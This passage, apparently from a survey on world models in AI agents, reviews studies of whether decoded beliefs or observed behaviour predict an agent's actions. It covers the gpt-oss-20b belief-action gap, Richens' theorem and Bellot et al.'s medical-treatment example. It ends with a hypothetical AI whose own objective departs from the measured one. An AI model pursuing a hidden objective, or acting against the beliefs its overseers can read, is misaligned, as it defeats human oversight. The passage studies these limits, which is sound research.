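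Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it acted over many steps in a text version of a grid with 142 possible states. The model had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before it began to reason, simple decoders could read from its internal activity whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy on states they hadn't trained on. They could also place it within one cell of its true position 96% of the time. After it had reasoned, accuracy fell to about 89% for the key and door and about 61% for position, yet its actions fitted the decoded beliefs better.

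That second finding relies on a rough estimate of what the model valued. The estimate predicted only 29% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Interventions gave more direct evidence. Transplanting reasoning text from another decision changed the model's action to match, whereas the researchers' edits to its internal activity had little effect. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway, so an overseer with an accurate readout of its beliefs would have wrongly expected it to turn.

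### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Richens and colleagues treat their "no model-free path" conclusion as a reason to build explicit world models, and some developers have adopted this reasoning. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models, and presents a language model trained to simulate the environments in which other agents work.

The project may be a good idea, but the theorem is not a reason for it, because it applies equally to agents trained without an explicit model. It doesn't show which approach needs less data or computing power, or which is more likely to succeed.

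The two approaches can also overlap. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a language model can learn both to predict its environment and to choose actions by learning to predict text, without separate models or training objectives. It adds that explicit training on records of actions and their results can improve the predictions.

Explicit models have practical advantages and drawbacks. According to *Internalizing the Future* (2026), separate simulators help web-browsing agents deliberate, but may slow the agents down and may not match the policy that uses them. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* cites environments whose transition function has an exponentially shorter description than the optimal action values a model-free agent has to learn, so a model would be much easier to store. Experiments can answer these questions of efficiency.

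Richens and colleagues also argue that the difficulty of learning a model of the world limits strong AI. Training a general agent must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, because anyone who had the agent could extract the model. This argument is sound for data, since extraction needs no new experience of the environment, but weaker for computing time. When extraction takes 10⁶² questions, training the agent could be feasible even though nobody could ever extract its full model.

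The limit also depends on what makes an environment hard to predict. Regret compares the agent with the best possible agent, so pure chance doesn't cause regret. An agent that knows a coin is fair has no regret when it loses a bet on it. Regularities do cause regret when an ideal agent would exploit them but nobody has enough data to learn them, as with a new disease. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent would then have to learn as it goes, only as fast as the environment responds.

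An agent could be very useful or very dangerous without reaching the theorem's standard of generality. A system that writes software, for example, needs an accurate model of computers but not of the weather. The theorem therefore limits how well an agent can do only in areas it can't learn about.

### Does behaviour predict what an agent will do in new conditions?

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that inferring an agent's model of the world from its choices gives an observer little ability to predict what it will do in a new environment, even on generous assumptions. They suppose that an AI has a causal model, always takes the action that is best according to that model, and is right about the effects of every action in the environment where it trained. The observer sees all the AI's decisions there and their results.

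In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. These are the results in training:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Abnormal | 60% | 33% | 33% |

B is better overall, with 60% of patients recovering instead of 40%. Now suppose a second drug gives everyone normal blood pressure. B may no longer be the better choice, because the table doesn't show whether normal blood pressure helps B to work or is merely common among people for whom B works anyway. Only the patients who already had normal blood pressure are sure to respond as before. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the training results exactly. In one, B cures 80% of patients and A cures 20%, while in the other, B cures 40% and A 80%. The observer doesn't know which of these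 models the AI has, so can't tell which treatment it will choose.

Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure doesn't change, B cures more than A does, and the difference equals 20% of all patients. The other 60% might all be cured only by A or all be cured only by B, so the AI could believe that B's overall advantage is anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage points. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other one's known advantage is larger than the share of patients whose response is unknown. If 90% of patients had normal blood pressure to begin with, and recovered at the same rates, B's known advantage would be 45 points and only 10% of patients would have an unknown response. The observer could then be sure that the AI wouldn't choose A.

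Behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new conditions were already common in training. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the range of decisions it might make. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what the change is, no amount of training data can rule out any decision.

This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, in which Richens and Everitt recover an agent's causal model from its decisions. Their observer sees how the agent responds to every change in conditions, including the one in question, whereas Bellot and colleagues' observer sees only the training environment. A transition function extracted from an agent with many goals would not fully make up for the missing observations, because it may not determine which of two simultaneous variables affects the other.

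The same problem limits what an observer can learn about an AI's view of its own decisions. Bellot and colleagues consider a common definition of fairness, under which a decision is fair if its expected result would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. They prove that an AI's behaviour is always compatible with a belief that its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can never conclude that it is being unfair on purpose. Nor can the observer conclude that the AI believes its decisions are even close to fair. The observer can put tighter limits on what the AI believes about harm. For example, an AI that knows 90% of patients recover with the chosen treatment can't believe that more than 10% would have recovered only with the alternative.

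All of this assumes that the observer knows what the AI is trying to achieve. Suppose instead that the AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure shows a patient to be healthy. The guaranteed limits in the medical example then widen, and B could be up to 64 points worse than A by the AI's measure, or up to 82 points better. If the observer can't assume any connection between the AI's real objective and the measured one, the AI's behaviour in training places no limit on what it might prefer in new conditions.
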